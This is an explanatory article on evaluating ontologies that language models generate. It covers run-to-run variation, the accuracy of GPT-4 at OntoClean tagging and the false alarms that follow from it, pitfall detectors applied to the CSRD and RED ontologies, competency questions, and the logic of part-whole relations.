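Telling the model it was a wine expert made it slightly worse at classifying wines. The choice of ontology affected performance far more than the role did, perhaps because the wines ontology is smaller and better known.

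Köhler and Neuhaus point out that the right settings can make a model repeat its answer to an identical prompt, though rewording the prompt could still change the answer. Those settings may not be enough in a long elicitation. *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* elicited facts about ancient Babylon from GPT-4.1-mini ten times, with the temperature, which controls randomness, set to zero. Each run produced about 400 classes. On average, two runs shared 39% of their combined class names, although about two thirds of the classes in one run had a close match in meaning in another. Raising the temperature to 1 barely changed the overlap.

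### Eliciting a hierarchy to audit

One run of a model is therefore a sample from many possible hierarchies. Suppose a hierarchy has 20 links and the model gives its usual answer on each 90% of the time, independently. A single run then has a 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, chance of giving the usual answer on all 20. If an analyst asks each question five times and takes the majority answer, the chance rises to about 84%.

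Before repeating the questions, the analyst should specify the sense of each word. *Towards Ontology Construction with Language Models* did this by adding a description of each concept to every prompt that mentioned it, to stop the model from switching to another subject area. *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025) found that models generally favoured a definition in the prompt over their own associations, even when the definition belonged to a different label. But Bhattacharya and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fell back on a word's usual meaning.

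A definition can also have too much influence. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026), changing the definition of bias generally shifted four models' ratings more than people's, and small changes of phrasing could reverse the effect. The models' reported confidence barely changed. It is therefore better to record one definition with the hierarchy, and to measure uncertainty by rephrasing the question rather than by asking the model how sure it is.

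The spread of answers then helps to show what is wrong:

| Pattern in the answers | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| They vary until the prompt defines the word. | The word has two senses. | Make two classes. |
| They still vary after the prompt defines it. | The definition leaves the case open, or the model has no stable answer. | Ask the people who will use the hierarchy. |
| The model accepts each link in a chain but rejects the conclusion. | A link is false, or a word changes its sense along the way. | Check every link in the chain. |
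| The model makes each of two classes the parent of the other. | They are synonyms, or one answer is wrong. | Compare their definitions. |

Some pipelines discard evidence that a model contradicted itself. *Large Language Models for Scholarly Ontology Generation* (2024) describes a method that asks a model about each pair of research topics in both directions. If the model calls each topic broader than the other, a rule makes the one with the shorter name the parent. This works for "robotics" and "medical robotics", but it would put Vehicle under Bus. The rule also removes the contradiction from the finished hierarchy, so a later audit of the hierarchy can't detect it.

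Keeping only what recurs has a similar drawback. When *Foundations of LLM Knowledge Materialization* compared the entities common to three runs with those common to three others, the share with a close match rose from 58% to 75%. But entities that are rare on Wikidata recurred least, so a strict filter tends to remove obscure material even when it is correct. An analyst can instead keep every link and record how many runs produced it.

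A high count shows only that the model keeps giving the same answer. All the runs come from one model, so they can repeat the same mistake. If the model has learned that mobility scooters are bicycles, that false link may turn up in all 20 runs and look more reliable than a true link that turned up in 12.

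## GPT-4 as tagger: what label accuracy does and does not show

Auditing a hierarchy requires tagging its classes. The experts who tagged PROTON spent about a minute on each class and often disagreed, so a language model that did the job in seconds would be attractive. In *Using Large Language Models for OntoClean-based Ontology Refinement*, Yihang Zhao, Neil Vetter and Kaveh Aryan report that GPT-4 got only about 4% of identity and rigidity tags wrong. But an audit uses the tags to find bad links, and a tagger this accurate can still raise more false alarms than true ones.

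### The 2024 study

The study grew out of a hackathon at King's College London in August 2023. It used two ontologies: the Mini Pizza Ontology, a teaching example about pizzas and their ingredients, and an upper ontology of very general concepts. The first prompt was a single sentence, "Label this ontology with OntoClean criteria." The second added definitions of the meta-properties. The classes were given either as a flat list or as an outline, with each class indented under a parent. Zhao, Vetter and Aryan ran every combination 30 times on each of two models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for a total of 480 runs.

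The researchers discarded every run that used a flat list, because the outputs "lacked dependency or hierarchy" and were unusable. These are the approximate shares of wrong tags in the remaining runs. The text gives no rates for GPT-4 on unity or dependence.

| Model and prompt | Identity | Unity | Rigidity | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one sentence | 60–70% | 60–70% | 35–40% | 35–40% |
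| GPT-3.5, with definitions | 60–70% | 60–70% | 25–30% | 25–30% |
| GPT-4 | 4% | – | 4% | – |

GPT-3.5 was less accurate at choosing between +I and −I for identity than random guessing, which would be right about half the time. The model was therefore probably applying a consistent idea of identity that differed from the answer key's. Definitions didn't help GPT-4 with unity. The study attributes this to the definitions being abstract and lacking clear examples.

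The 30 runs show how steadily a model answers. They don't make the test any larger, because every run tags the same classes.

### What the answer key leaves open

In this study, a tag counts as wrong if it differs from the answer key. Zhao, Vetter and Aryan call their benchmarks carefully curated, but they don't say who wrote the key or how many classes it covered. They also explain the meta-properties differently from Guarino and Welty. They tag Water −I because they consider it indistinguishable, whereas Guarino and Welty identify an amount of matter by its parts. They describe +U entities as indivisible, but a hammer is +U even though it has a head and a handle. If the key follows these readings, a model could match it with tags that Guarino and Welty would reject.

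GPT-4 had probably also seen some of the material in training. The Pizza Ontology is a well-known teaching example, and Guarino and Welty's papers print the tags for general classes like Entity and Physical Object. The study didn't test an ontology written after the models' training, so it can't show how much they relied on memory rather than judgment.

The mix of classes matters too, as it did for PROTON. If 4% of the classes weren't rigid, always answering "rigid" would be as accurate as GPT-4.

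### Later tests

Nobody seems to have repeated this test of OntoClean tags with newer models. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model may well make fewer mistakes. Later studies have examined related abilities, but their results are hard to combine. Li, Garijo and Poveda-Villalón (2025) reviewed the field in *Large Language Models for Ontology Engineering* and found no common datasets or measures.

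One of these studies, *Failures and Successes to Learn a Core Conceptual Distinction* (Hu, van Paridon and Lupyan, 2026), suggests that GPT-4 really did improve on GPT-3.5. People and models rated 208 statements from −3 (false) to +3 (true). People gave "airplanes have wings" 2.9, and 2.6 when the statement began "because they are airplanes". With the same opening, "airplanes have passengers" fell from 1.8 to 0.6. After the researchers allowed for how common each property is, GPT-3.5's ratings barely separated properties like having wings from properties like having passengers, while GPT-4's separated them clearly.

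This distinction is similar to rigidity but not the same. Students attend classes because they are students, but none of them has to be a student. A model could therefore identify which properties come with a class and still fail to identify whether a thing can stop belonging to it.

In *Knowledge Engineering with Large Language Models*, Tsaneva, Herwanto and colleagues tested whether models could find mistakes directly. They took 82 formal statements that students had written for their own ontologies, along with what each student had meant. For example, a student who means "every famous actor plays a main character" might declare "famous actor" and "actor who plays a main character" equivalent, which would also make every actor in a main role famous. Experts judged that 26 of the statements did not match what the student meant. The last row of the table, added for comparison, shows a program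 that marks every statement as correct.

| Model | Accuracy | Mistakes found (of 26) | False alarms (of 56) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70.7% | 10 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 69.5% | 23 | 22 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 70.7% | 23 | 21 |
| Llama 3.3 | 59.8% | 17 | 24 |
| Always "correct" | 68.3% | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 have the same accuracy, even though one missed most of the mistakes and the other found nearly all of them. A program that never flags a mistake has an accuracy within three points of theirs.

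An earlier study, *LLM-driven Ontology Evaluation* by Tsaneva, Vasic and Sabou, reported much better results. ChatGPT checked similar statements from the Pizza Ontology and was right 96% of the time. Familiarity with pizzas could explain part of the gap, but the students' statements may have been harder. Tsaneva, Herwanto and colleagues have withheld the experts' answers from their public dataset to keep them out of future training data.

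The experts in that study also agreed with each other far more than the PROTON taggers did, with a kappa of 0.74 on whether a statement matched its intention. One likely reason is that they could compare the statement with the student's own words.

A model that is good at classifying single terms may not be good at handling the links between classes. *OntoLearner* (2026) reports that larger models were much better at assigning terms to types, with scores in finance rising from 22.2% to 71.8%. Scores for finding subclass links in biology rose only from 2.0% to 10.8%. These low scores don't show that a model would miss a bad link it was shown, because finding links means working out a whole hierarchy, which is harder than sorting one term at a time. They are still a reason to measure link checking separately.

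### From wrong tags to false alarms

Suppose a hierarchy has 360 subclass links, and 3% of them, about 11, wrongly put a rigid class under an anti-rigid one. In the remaining links, both classes have the same rigidity. A tagger gets each class's rigidity tag wrong 4% of the time, and its mistakes are independent.

1. The check catches a bad link if both tags are right, which has a probability of 0.96 × 0.96, or about 92%. It therefore catches about 10 of the 11.
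2. A sound link between two rigid classes triggers a false alarm if the tagger gets the parent wrong and the child right. That has a probability of 0.04 × 0.96, or 3.84%.
3. A sound link between two anti-rigid classes triggers one if the tagger gets the child wrong and the parent right, which is equally likely.
4. The 349 sound links therefore produce about 13 false alarms.

Only 10 of the 23 flags (43%) are correct. False alarms outnumber the real defects because there are many more sound links to wrongly flag than defective links to catch.

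For a share *d* of bad links and an error rate *e*, the share of flags that are right is

d(1 − e) / (d(1 − e) + (1 − d)e)

This is above one half only when *e* is smaller than *d*. In other words, most flags are right only if the tagger makes mistakes less often than the hierarchy has bad links. A better hierarchy therefore needs a better tagger. The averages for the same 360 links are:

| Wrong tags | Bad links caught (of 10.8) | False alarms | Flags that are right |
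|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.6 | 3.5 | 75% |
| 4% | 10.0 | 13.4 | 43% |
| 10% | 8.7 | 31.4 | 22% |
| 30% | 5.3 | 73.3 | 7% |

The last row is roughly where GPT-3.5 stood on rigidity, even with the definitions in its prompt.

Real hierarchies would differ from this example in ways that change the number of false alarms. Many correct links put an anti-rigid class under a rigid one, like Student under Person. The tagger would have to get both tags wrong to raise a false alarm on such a link, which happens only 0.16% of the time. False alarms also cluster, because each class has a single tag that applies to all its links. If the tagger wrongly labels Vehicle anti-rigid and Vehicle has 20 rigid children, the check raises 20 false alarms, all of which a reviewer can clear by correcting that one tag.

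### When the builder is also the tagger

The assumption of independence is hardest to defend when one model both writes the hierarchy and tags it, because the same misreading can produce a bad link and hide it. Take the link "every bicycle is a stock item" from the shop's catalogue. A model might write that link because it treats a stock item as an article made for sale, which a bicycle remains after someone buys it. If it uses the same reading when it tags the classes, it will tag both as rigid, and the link will pass. A model that treated a stock item as something the shop currently has for sale would tag that class as anti-rigid, but it would also have been less likely to write the link.

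Overall accuracy may not reveal this. If every class except the top one has a single parent, 360 links connect 361 classes, and a 4% error rate means about 14 wrong tags. If 11 of those are on the parents in the 11 bad links, the check misses every bad link even though 96% of the tags are right.

In a milder case, the misunderstanding carries over to the tag for half of the bad links, and the other mistakes are independent as before. The check then catches 5 of the 11 bad links and still raises about 13 false alarms. Nobody seems to have measured how often a misunderstanding carries over. Zhao, Vetter and Aryan couldn't have measured it, because their models didn't write the ontologies they tagged.

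### A different tagger

Using another model for the tags should help if the two models make different mistakes. If three taggers each err independently on 4% of tags, a majority vote would be wrong on about 0.5%. The check would then catch nearly all 11 bad links and raise about two false alarms. Three runs of one model wouldn't achieve this, because they can make the same mistakes.

Tsaneva, Herwanto and colleagues found some evidence that models differ in which mistakes they recognise. When asked to name the type of mistake in a statement, DeepSeek V3 was best at recognising a wrong equivalence, like the one about famous actors, and Llama 3.3 never recognised it. GPT-4o was best at recognising a restriction attached to the wrong class. But the test included only four wrong equivalences and three misplaced restrictions. The researchers suggest having one model pick out suspicious statements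 and another confirm them, but they didn't test this. Models trained on similar texts could also misread "stock item" in the same way.

A new tagger's accuracy also has to be measured, even when the tagger is an update of the old one. *My Ontologist* (2024) describes a GPT-4 assistant for ontology work whose progress suffered when the release of GPT-4o changed the model's behaviour.

### Tags without the hierarchy

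A tagger that is shown Bicycle indented under Stock Item can choose tags that fit the link even if the link is wrong. Hiding the hierarchy prevents this. Zhao, Vetter and Aryan got nothing usable from flat lists, and theirs is the only direct evidence on tagging without a hierarchy. However, they gave the models a whole list at once, and their complaint that the output lacked a hierarchy is odd, because a tag doesn't need one. Asking a current model about one class at a time might work much better.

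The tagger would still need a definition of each class, or would have to guess from the name. If the builder supplies the definition, it can contain the same misunderstanding. Someone who reads that a stock item is "an article made for sale" will reasonably tag it as rigid. The link is then consistent with the definition, but a stocktaking rule that covers every stock item will also cover the bicycle in Ana's courtyard. The people who run the shop are better placed to notice this than a second tagger.

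### Human review

People can review the flags and dismiss false alarms, but a model's suggestions affect their judgment. In *Large Language Models Assisting Ontology Evaluation* (2025), Lippolis, Saeedizade and colleagues asked 19 ontology engineers whether ontologies could answer particular questions. Each engineer had suggestions from OpenAI's o1-preview for half the tasks.

| Tasks where the model was | Accuracy without suggestions | Accuracy with suggestions |
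|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 83% |
| Wrong | 72% | 44% |

Wrong suggestions lowered the engineers' accuracy about twice as much as correct ones raised it. On these figures, suggestions help overall only if more than about 69% of them are right. The model was right about 70% of the time, and the engineers' overall accuracy didn't change significantly. In the example with 360 links, only 43% of the flags are right. The figures don't transfer directly to reviewing flags, because that is a different task and people who know that most flags are false may be more sceptical.

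How the software presents a flag may also matter. Only 32% of the engineers endorsed the plain yes-or-no recommendation, and Lippolis and colleagues recommend giving reasons for it. A rigidity flag can include an example, such as a bicycle that a customer has just bought. The reviewer can then decide whether that bicycle is still a stock item without relying on the tags.

Reviewing only the flagged links won't find the bad links that the check missed. If the builder's misunderstandings made the check miss all 11 bad links, a reviewer who examines 50 randomly chosen links that passed, and recognises any bad one on sight, has about a four in five chance of finding at least one. If the mistakes were independent, only about one bad link would have passed, and the chance would be about one in eight.

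## Two ontologies generated from company reports and news stories

Zhao, Vetter and Aryan tested a language model's tags on ontologies that the model hadn't written. Lisena and colleagues had a model write two large ontologies and then searched them for defects without using tags. One, CSRD, has 361 classes and covers what large companies report about sustainability. The other, RED, has 601 classes and comes from BBC news stories.

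### From documents to classes

The CSRD ontology is named after the Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, a European law that makes companies publish standard information about their environmental and social record. The researchers generated it from annual reports by Bouygues, LVMH and Nestlé and a non-financial report by Nestlé. They cut the longest documents into segments of about 50 pages, generated an ontology for each segment, and merged the results. The model extracted too much detail from shorter segments and could overlook relevant concepts in longer ones. For RED, they joined 30 short documents into one text and generated the ontology from that.

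The pipeline works in six stages, from extracting entities to reviewing the finished file. The user first describes a use case, which every stage uses to filter out irrelevant material. When building the hierarchy, the model must trace each class back to one of seven fixed categories: Material, Agent, Process, Abstract Entity, Spatial Region, Temporal Region or Quality. It adds intermediate classes where the hierarchy would otherwise be flat, and it must not use vague groupings such as Legal Concept. The final stage looks for circular links and unnecessary parents.

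Other pipelines generate a draft and then debug it with external tools. Lisena and colleagues argue that theirs makes an ontology sound by design.

### Pitfall scanners

A pitfall scanner is a program that searches an ontology for known patterns of bad modelling. The best known is OOPS!, the OntOlogy Pitfall Scanner. Choi, Hwang and Lee (2025) report in *VSPO* that its catalogue draws on a study of about 700 ontologies. OOPS! looks for 41 pitfalls, such as circular subclass links and missing descriptions, and grades each as critical, important or minor.

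Scanners like OOPS! were designed mostly for ontologies written by people, so Lisena and colleagues built 19 more detectors based on mistakes that an ontology engineer had noticed in generated ontologies. One of them warns about disjointness declarations that shouldn't be there, whereas OOPS! warns when an ontology doesn't declare any classes disjoint. Their pipeline adds these declarations automatically, so it is more likely to add too many than too few.

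The detectors use four main methods:

| Method | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Graph query | It searches the file for a fixed pattern of statements. | Court is a child of Government Body and also of that class's own parent. |
| Logical reasoner | It works out what the statements imply and looks for contradictions. | None reported |
| Text similarity | It compares the names of classes or properties. | Media Organization and News Organization may be synonyms. |
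| Language model as judge | A filter selects suspicious cases and a model decides whether they are wrong. | Asset Protection may conflict with its parent, Wrongdoing. |

These results bear most directly on the hierarchy. The percentages are shares of all classes, and the counts in brackets are calculated from them.

| Possible defect | CSRD | RED |
|---|---|---|
| Parent and child conflict in meaning | 8.0% (29) | 8.7% (52) |
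| Related classes have no link | 7.8% (28) | 8.0% (48) |
| A class has only one child | 8.6% (31) | 10.1% (61) |
| Disjointness looks unnecessary | 1.9% (7) | 3.3% (20) |
| A parent is disjoint with its child | 0.3% (1) | 0.5% (3) |
| Logical inconsistency | 0% | 0% |

The detector for conflicting meanings flagged the link placing Asset Protection under Wrongdoing because the names had low similarity, and the link placing Harassment under Challenge because the names had "opposite polarity". Both links look wrong, but these are poor reasons for rejecting them. A nurse is a person even though the words "nurse" and "person" aren't similar, and harassment isn't the opposite of a challenge.

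Lisena and colleagues also average the rates across detectors and get 0.9% for CSRD and 1.5% for RED. They conclude that the defects affect only a small fraction of each ontology. But they use the harmonic mean, which for *n* rates is

n / (1/r₁ + 1/r₂ + … + 1/rₙ)

The smallest rates dominate this mean, and a single rate of zero would make it zero, so the published figures must leave out the detectors that found nothing. The ordinary average over all 19 detectors is 4.3% for CSRD and 3.6% for RED. The CSRD average is several times the published figure, and it ranks CSRD as worse than RED, whereas the published figures rank it as better.

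### Empty classes and a score of zero

In one of the contradictions, the file makes Data Provider a child of Company but also declares the two classes disjoint. Data Provider therefore can't have any instances, and logicians call such a class unsatisfiable. Every class below it must be empty too, since an instance of any of them would also be a data provider.

An ontology can contain an unsatisfiable class and still be consistent. It is consistent if its statements can all be true together, and both statements about Data Provider are true if no data providers exist. The ontology becomes inconsistent when someone adds an actual data provider to it.

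The zero for logical inconsistency could therefore be correct if the reasoner checked only whether each ontology as a whole was consistent. But Lisena and colleagues define that category to include unsatisfiable classes, and their graph query had already found about four of them. They don't explain the discrepancy. Perhaps the program never uses the reasoner to check individual classes, or the category excludes cases that the graph query covers. In either case, the zero is not evidence that every class can have instances. There may also be more than four unsatisfiable classes, because a query that compares each class only with its direct parent would miss a class that is disjoint with its grandparent.

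Merging could have produced the contradiction in CSRD, if one segment's ontology treated two classes as disjoint siblings and another treated them as parent and child. Merging can't explain the three cases in RED, which the pipeline generated in one piece. The final stage is supposed to check the hierarchy's logic, but it missed these contradictions, so the design doesn't guarantee soundness.

The contradiction doesn't show which statement to delete. If every data provider is a company, the statement that the two classes are disjoint is wrong. But national statistics offices also provide data, and they aren't companies. If they count as data providers, then only some data providers are companies, and both statements are wrong.

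### How far to trust the flags

Nobody checked the flags by hand, so the rates measure how often the detectors flagged something, not how many defects the ontologies contain. Lisena and colleagues acknowledge that some flags concern acceptable choices. For example, one detector flags the property name "hasAppointment" because it repeats the class Appointment, but shortening it to "has" would make it less informative. Another flags Corporate Acquisition and Corporate Takeover as possible synonyms, although people in business distinguish them. The same class can also trigger several detectors, so adding up the percentages would count some classes more than once.

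The study has no human-written ontology for comparison, so it can't show that these pitfalls are more common in generated ontologies. People make some of the same mistakes, as Wikidata's class hierarchy shows. Three of the five authors work for Lettria, the company that built the generator, so they have an interest in low pitfall rates. However, they have published the detectors and both ontologies, so other researchers can check the flags.

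### Tagging four of the links

None of the 19 detectors tests rigidity or identity. OntoClean tests both, and four links from the study give some idea of what it would add. The tags in this table come from an analysis separate from the study, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

| Child and parent | Child's tag | Parent's tag | OntoClean result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, Agent | +R | ~R | Clash |
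| Asset Protection, Wrongdoing | +R | ~R | Clash |
| Data Provider, Company | ~R | +R | No clash |
| Facility, Building | ~R | +R | No clash |

The reported defects don't include the link from Person to Agent. One detector relies on that link to suggest extending a property from companies, people and regulatory bodies to all agents. Guarino and Welty tagged Agent as anti-rigid and removed similar links from their own example. Agent is one of the pipeline's seven fixed categories, so their tag would create a clash for every class of people or organisations. If "agent" means something with the capacity to act, the class is arguably rigid and the clash disappears. Defining Agent would settle all these cases.

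The second clash gives a better reason than low similarity for not placing Asset Protection under Wrongdoing. Moving savings into a trust to protect them from creditors could be illegal in one country and legal in another, so the same transfer might not have been wrongdoing. The +R tag for Asset Protection is more debatable, because it assumes that a transfer's purpose is essential to it.

OntoClean would miss the problem with Data Provider. A company can stop supplying data and still exist, so the class is anti-rigid, and OntoClean allows anti-rigid classes under rigid ones. The tags don't help find the contradiction or the counterexample, a statistics office, that makes the link false.

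Placing Facility under Building is also wrong, because a wind farm is a facility but not a building. The scanner flagged Building only because it has a single child, so adding Warehouse as a second child would clear the flag without correcting the false link.

Identity would matter more for how the pipeline handles quantities. Its first stage turns any measurement with a unit or currency into a separate entity. If two companies each report spending €5 million, the ontology needs a rule for whether that is one amount or two. Guarino and Welty needed a similar rule for durations and intervals.

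These four examples can't show how often OntoClean would find something new. Three of them come from pairs that the detectors had already flagged, and Person under Agent is a familiar problem. A fairer test would tag a random sample of links from the published files and compare any clashes to the detectors' flags.

### Competency questions

Other recent evaluations start from an ontology's purpose. A competency question is a question that an ontology should be able to answer, and engineers have used such questions as requirements since the 1990s. One example, from a music project, is "Who built and/or renovated an organ?" To answer it, an ontology needs classes for people and organs and a way to say that someone built or renovated an organ. An engineer usually tests whether the ontology can answer the question by rewriting it as a formal query.

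In a system called OE-Assist, Lippolis and colleagues tested whether language models could do this checking. They collected 1,393 questions, each paired with an ontology, and models had generated 1,336 of the ontologies. The correct answer was "yes, the ontology covers this" for 86% of the questions, so they scored the models on the average of two F-measures, one for "yes" and one for "no". OpenAI's o1-preview scored 0.66, o3-mini 0.58 and GPT-4o 0.48, while random guessing scored 0.43. On the 57 human-made ontologies, o1-preview scored only 0.46. All three models are now old, and current ones may do better.

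Competency questions can expose a gap that no check on existing links would find. An insurance ontology without a class for premium payments can't be used to answer "When is the premium due?", even if its other classes are sound. But an ontology can pass a competency question even when its hierarchy is broken. "Which companies provide data?" needs a class for companies and a class for data providers, and an ontology with both would probably pass even if its Data Provider class must always be empty.

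Choi and colleagues therefore trained a model to generate questions about places where a class's written definition and its formal statements disagree. In their example, the definition says that herbivores eat only plants or parts of plants. The formal version uses "and" instead of "or", so it says that herbivores eat only things that are both plants and parts of plants. A reasoner doesn't detect this mismatch because it doesn't process the written definition. GPT-4.1 generated general questions, such as which animals are herbivores, while the trained model generated the question of whether herbivores eat only things that are either plants or parts of plants.

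To get training material, they had GPT-4.1 write definitions from the formal statements of six ontologies. They then created mismatches by removing a statement from one side or the other, or by changing a logical word such as "and" to "or". These are the scores on the questions that target a mismatch:

| Model | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| VSPO, the trained model | 75.0% | 62.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.0% | 34.0% |
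| Llama 3.1 8B, before training | 29.8% | 20.5% |

A generated question counts as correct here if its wording is similar enough to that of a reference question. This doesn't test whether the question would reveal the mistake, and a person still has to check the questions. Swapping "and" for "or" would probably barely change a question's score, although that word is the only mistake in the herbivore example. The mismatches are also artificial, with one for each term, and definitions in real ontologies are often vaguer.

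### Asking models to find mistakes

The judge in Lisena's detectors may be no more reliable than the models that Tsaneva and colleagues tested on students' formal statements. Only 41% to 56% of those models' flags were right. If the same precision applied to the 81 flags for conflicting meanings in CSRD and RED, 33 to 45 would be real conflicts. This estimate is rough because the students' statements mostly concerned restrictions such as "every wedding has at least one guest", rather than subclass links.

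Tsaneva and colleagues also asked the models to explain the mistakes and to write correct versions. Claude Sonnet 3.7 did best at both. It earned 92% of the available points for its explanations, and 79% of its rewritten statements were correct, compared with 67% for GPT-4o and 68% for DeepSeek V3. All the models used technical terms well, even when their reasoning was wrong, and the researchers worry that beginners may mistake this fluency for expertise.

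### Comparison with expert ontologies

Another way to judge a generated ontology is to compare it with one that experts wrote. In *Extended NeOn-GPT*, Fathallah, Das and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in four domains with four models: GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek V3.2. Each model received a description of 120 to 150 words, keywords, examples and fragments of existing ontologies. In the table, depth is the number of levels in the hierarchy.

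| Domain | Expert classes | Generated classes | Expert depth | Generated depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 138 | 51–267 | 3 | 1–3 |
| Cheminformatics | 349 | 32–163 | 5 | 1–3 |
| Environmental microbiology | 8,892 | 92–342 | 27 | 1–3 |
| Sewer networks | 115 | 110–141 | 4 | 2–4 |

No model got beyond three levels in microbiology, and Fathallah and colleagues describe this as a systematic limitation of language models. Their prompts may be partly responsible. The pipeline gives the model targets for size and depth, and the published example is at least 30 entities and three levels of subclasses. The models also had only a short description to work from, which is very little material for building 27 levels.

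They measured similarity of meaning by finding the closest expert class for each generated one. Most scores fell between 0.5 and 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match. Microbiology scored highest, which they attribute to scientific vocabulary that is common in training data. But its expert ontology also has far more classes, which makes a close match easier to find.

A link can get a high similarity score and still be false, because the method turns each link into a short text, and "every vehicle is a bicycle" contains the same words as "every bicycle is a vehicle". Nejah, Harzallah and colleagues reviewed 20 studies in *What Do Current Evaluation Practices Evaluate About LLMs in Ontology-Oriented Generation?* and found little testing of whether a model's answers fit together. A model can get credit for saying that dogs are mammals and mammals are animals, and lose little for adding that every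 animal is a dog. They also point out that comparison with a single expert ontology can penalise valid alternatives.

Fathallah and colleagues do check how the statements fit together, using OOPS! and two reasoners. When a tool finds a problem, their pipeline sends the error message and the relevant part of the ontology back to the language model, which proposes a repair. This can repeat up to 25 times for each check. Before repair, 7 of the 16 drafts were inconsistent, and 14 had critical pitfalls according to the results table, or 13 according to the text. After repair, no drafts were inconsistent or had critical pitfalls.

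This is the external debugging that Lisena and colleagues hoped to make unnecessary, and it would probably have caught their Data Provider contradiction, because it checks for unsatisfiable classes as well as inconsistency. But the zeros are weaker evidence than they appear, because the pipeline keeps making repairs until the same tools stop reporting errors, and it doesn't try to fix pitfalls that OOPS! grades as important or minor. Fathallah and colleagues also warn that a model may remove a faulty element instead of correcting it. Deleting Data Provider, for example, would clear the contradiction but leave the ontology with no class for the statistics office or the companies that sell data.

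## A musician's hand and an orchestra: checking part-whole claims

A hand is part of a musician and a musician is part of an orchestra, but the hand doesn't seem to be part of the orchestra. This puzzle appears in an ontology engineering textbook, LibreTexts' *Part Whole Relations*. Either part links aren't transitive, or the example uses "part" in two senses. Subclass links don't raise this puzzle, because they are transitive.

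Software that draws conclusions from an ontology needs an answer on whether a musician's hand is part of the orchestra. For example, a stage-crew robot might have to put out a chair for every part of the orchestra. If it combines "the hand is part of the musician" with "the musician is part of the orchestra", it will put out a chair for each hand.

### The axioms of parthood

Mereology, the study of parts and wholes, usually starts from three axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mereology* (2003) sets out. P(x,y) means that x is part of y.

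| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Reflexivity | P(x,x) | Everything is part of itself. |
| Antisymmetry | (P(x,y) ∧ P(y,x)) → x = y | Two different things are never part of each other. |
| Transitivity | (P(x,y) ∧ P(y,z)) → P(x,z) | A part of a part is a part of the whole. |

Reflexivity, the rule that everything is part of itself, is mostly a convention. People rarely call an orchestra part of itself, and by "part" they usually mean a *proper* part, which is any part other than the whole.

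Antisymmetry allows a part-whole loop only when the things in it are identical. In a string orchestra, the strings are part of the orchestra and the orchestra is part of the strings, because they are the same thing. In a symphony orchestra, which also has other instruments, one of those two claims must be false.

Many theories add a principle called supplementation, under which anything with a proper part has another part that doesn't overlap the first. If the brass section is a proper part of the orchestra, the orchestra must also have a part outside the brass section. A file that lists only the brass is therefore incomplete, though it doesn't contradict itself.

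Two stronger principles are more controversial. Extensionality means that two different things can't have exactly the same proper parts. If a club's members are its parts, Guarino and Welty's bridge and poker clubs would be a single club. The principle of unrestricted sums means that any things at all, however scattered, make up a further thing. The sum of x and y is a thing z such that

O(w,z) ↔ (O(w,x) ∨ O(w,y)), for every w,

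where O(w,z) means that w and z have a part in common. By this principle, the conductor's left shoe and the Moon together make up an object.

### Six kinds of part

Winston, Chaffin and Herrmann (1987), in *A Taxonomy of Part-Whole Relations*, argue that transitivity appears to fail only because English uses "part of" for several relations. They distinguish six such relations by whether the part has a particular position that supports its function, whether it is the same sort of thing as the whole, and whether it can, in principle, be separated from the whole.

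| Kind | Example | Functional | Same sort | Separable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component of an object | Handle, cup | Yes | No | Yes |
| Member of a collection | Tree, forest | No | No | Yes |
| Portion of a mass | Slice, pie | No | Yes | Yes |
| Stuff of an object | Steel, bike | No | No | No |
| Feature of an activity | Paying, shopping | Yes | No | No |
| Place in an area | Everglades, Florida | No | Yes | No |

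In their version of the puzzle, Simpson's arm is part of Simpson, and Simpson is part of the Philosophy Department, which seems to make the arm part of the department. More precise words remove the problem. The arm is a *component* of Simpson, but Simpson is a *member* of the department, so it doesn't follow that the arm is a component or a member of the department. By contrast, a finger is a component of a hand and a hand is a component of a body, so the finger is a component of the body.

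Winston and colleagues give an example of transitivity failing for each of the 15 ways to pair two different kinds of part-whole relation. In one, a handle is part of a spoon, and a spoon is part of eating soup, but the handle isn't part of eating soup.

The solution depends on how an analyst labels each link, and the labels aren't always obvious. An orchestra's players sit in set places and have set functions, so by the first question they are components, like the parts of a machine. The hand is also a component of the musician, so the theory would allow the conclusion it was meant to block, that the hand is part of the orchestra. To avoid this, the analyst has to call the musician a member of the orchestra.

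Winston and colleagues sometimes seem to choose the label to fit the conclusion. They think it is wrong to say that a refrigerator is part of a house, although it is part of the kitchen and the kitchen is part of the house. They take this as a sign that the kitchen is only a place in the house, not a component. Someone who thinks a kitchen has a function in a house could label it a component and accept that the refrigerator is part of the house.

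The number of kinds isn't settled either. In *An empirical taxonomy of part-whole relations*, Chaffin, Herrmann and Winston (1988) asked people to sort examples and found three major types: parts, such as a cup's handle; stuff, such as a cup's china; and phases, such as adolescence in growing up.

Chaining only part-whole links of the same kind may not be enough to prevent errors with membership. If an orchestra joins a national association of orchestras, its violinists don't become members of the association. Winston and colleagues could call the orchestra a component of the association, as they do with Belgium and NATO. But software that reads two "member of" links would still chain them, so it is safer never to chain membership.

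### Combining part links with subclass links

A part link between two classes can have two meanings, which combine with subclass links in opposite directions.

| Part link | Subclass link | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Every trombone has a slide. | Every bass trombone is a trombone. | Every bass trombone has a slide. |
| Every trombone slide is part of a trombone. | Every trombone is a brass instrument. | Every trombone slide is part of a brass instrument. |

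Winston and colleagues accept that if wings are parts of birds and birds are creatures, then wings are parts of creatures. This inference is valid if the first claim means that every wing belongs to a bird. If it means that every bird has wings, the same reasoning leads to the false conclusion that every creature has wings. A model's claim that "wings are parts of birds" could have either meaning, so the question put to the model has to specify "every wing" or "every bird."

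### Three checks on a small example

These distinctions lead to three checks:

1. **No cycles.** If a chain of part links leads back to where it started, either all the names on it refer to one thing or a link is wrong.
2. **No chaining across kinds.** Two part links support a third only if they are of the same kind, and membership links never do.
3. **No subclass link in place of another relation.** The analyst reads each subclass link as "is a kind of", "is part of" and "is made of", and flags it if one of the last two fits better.

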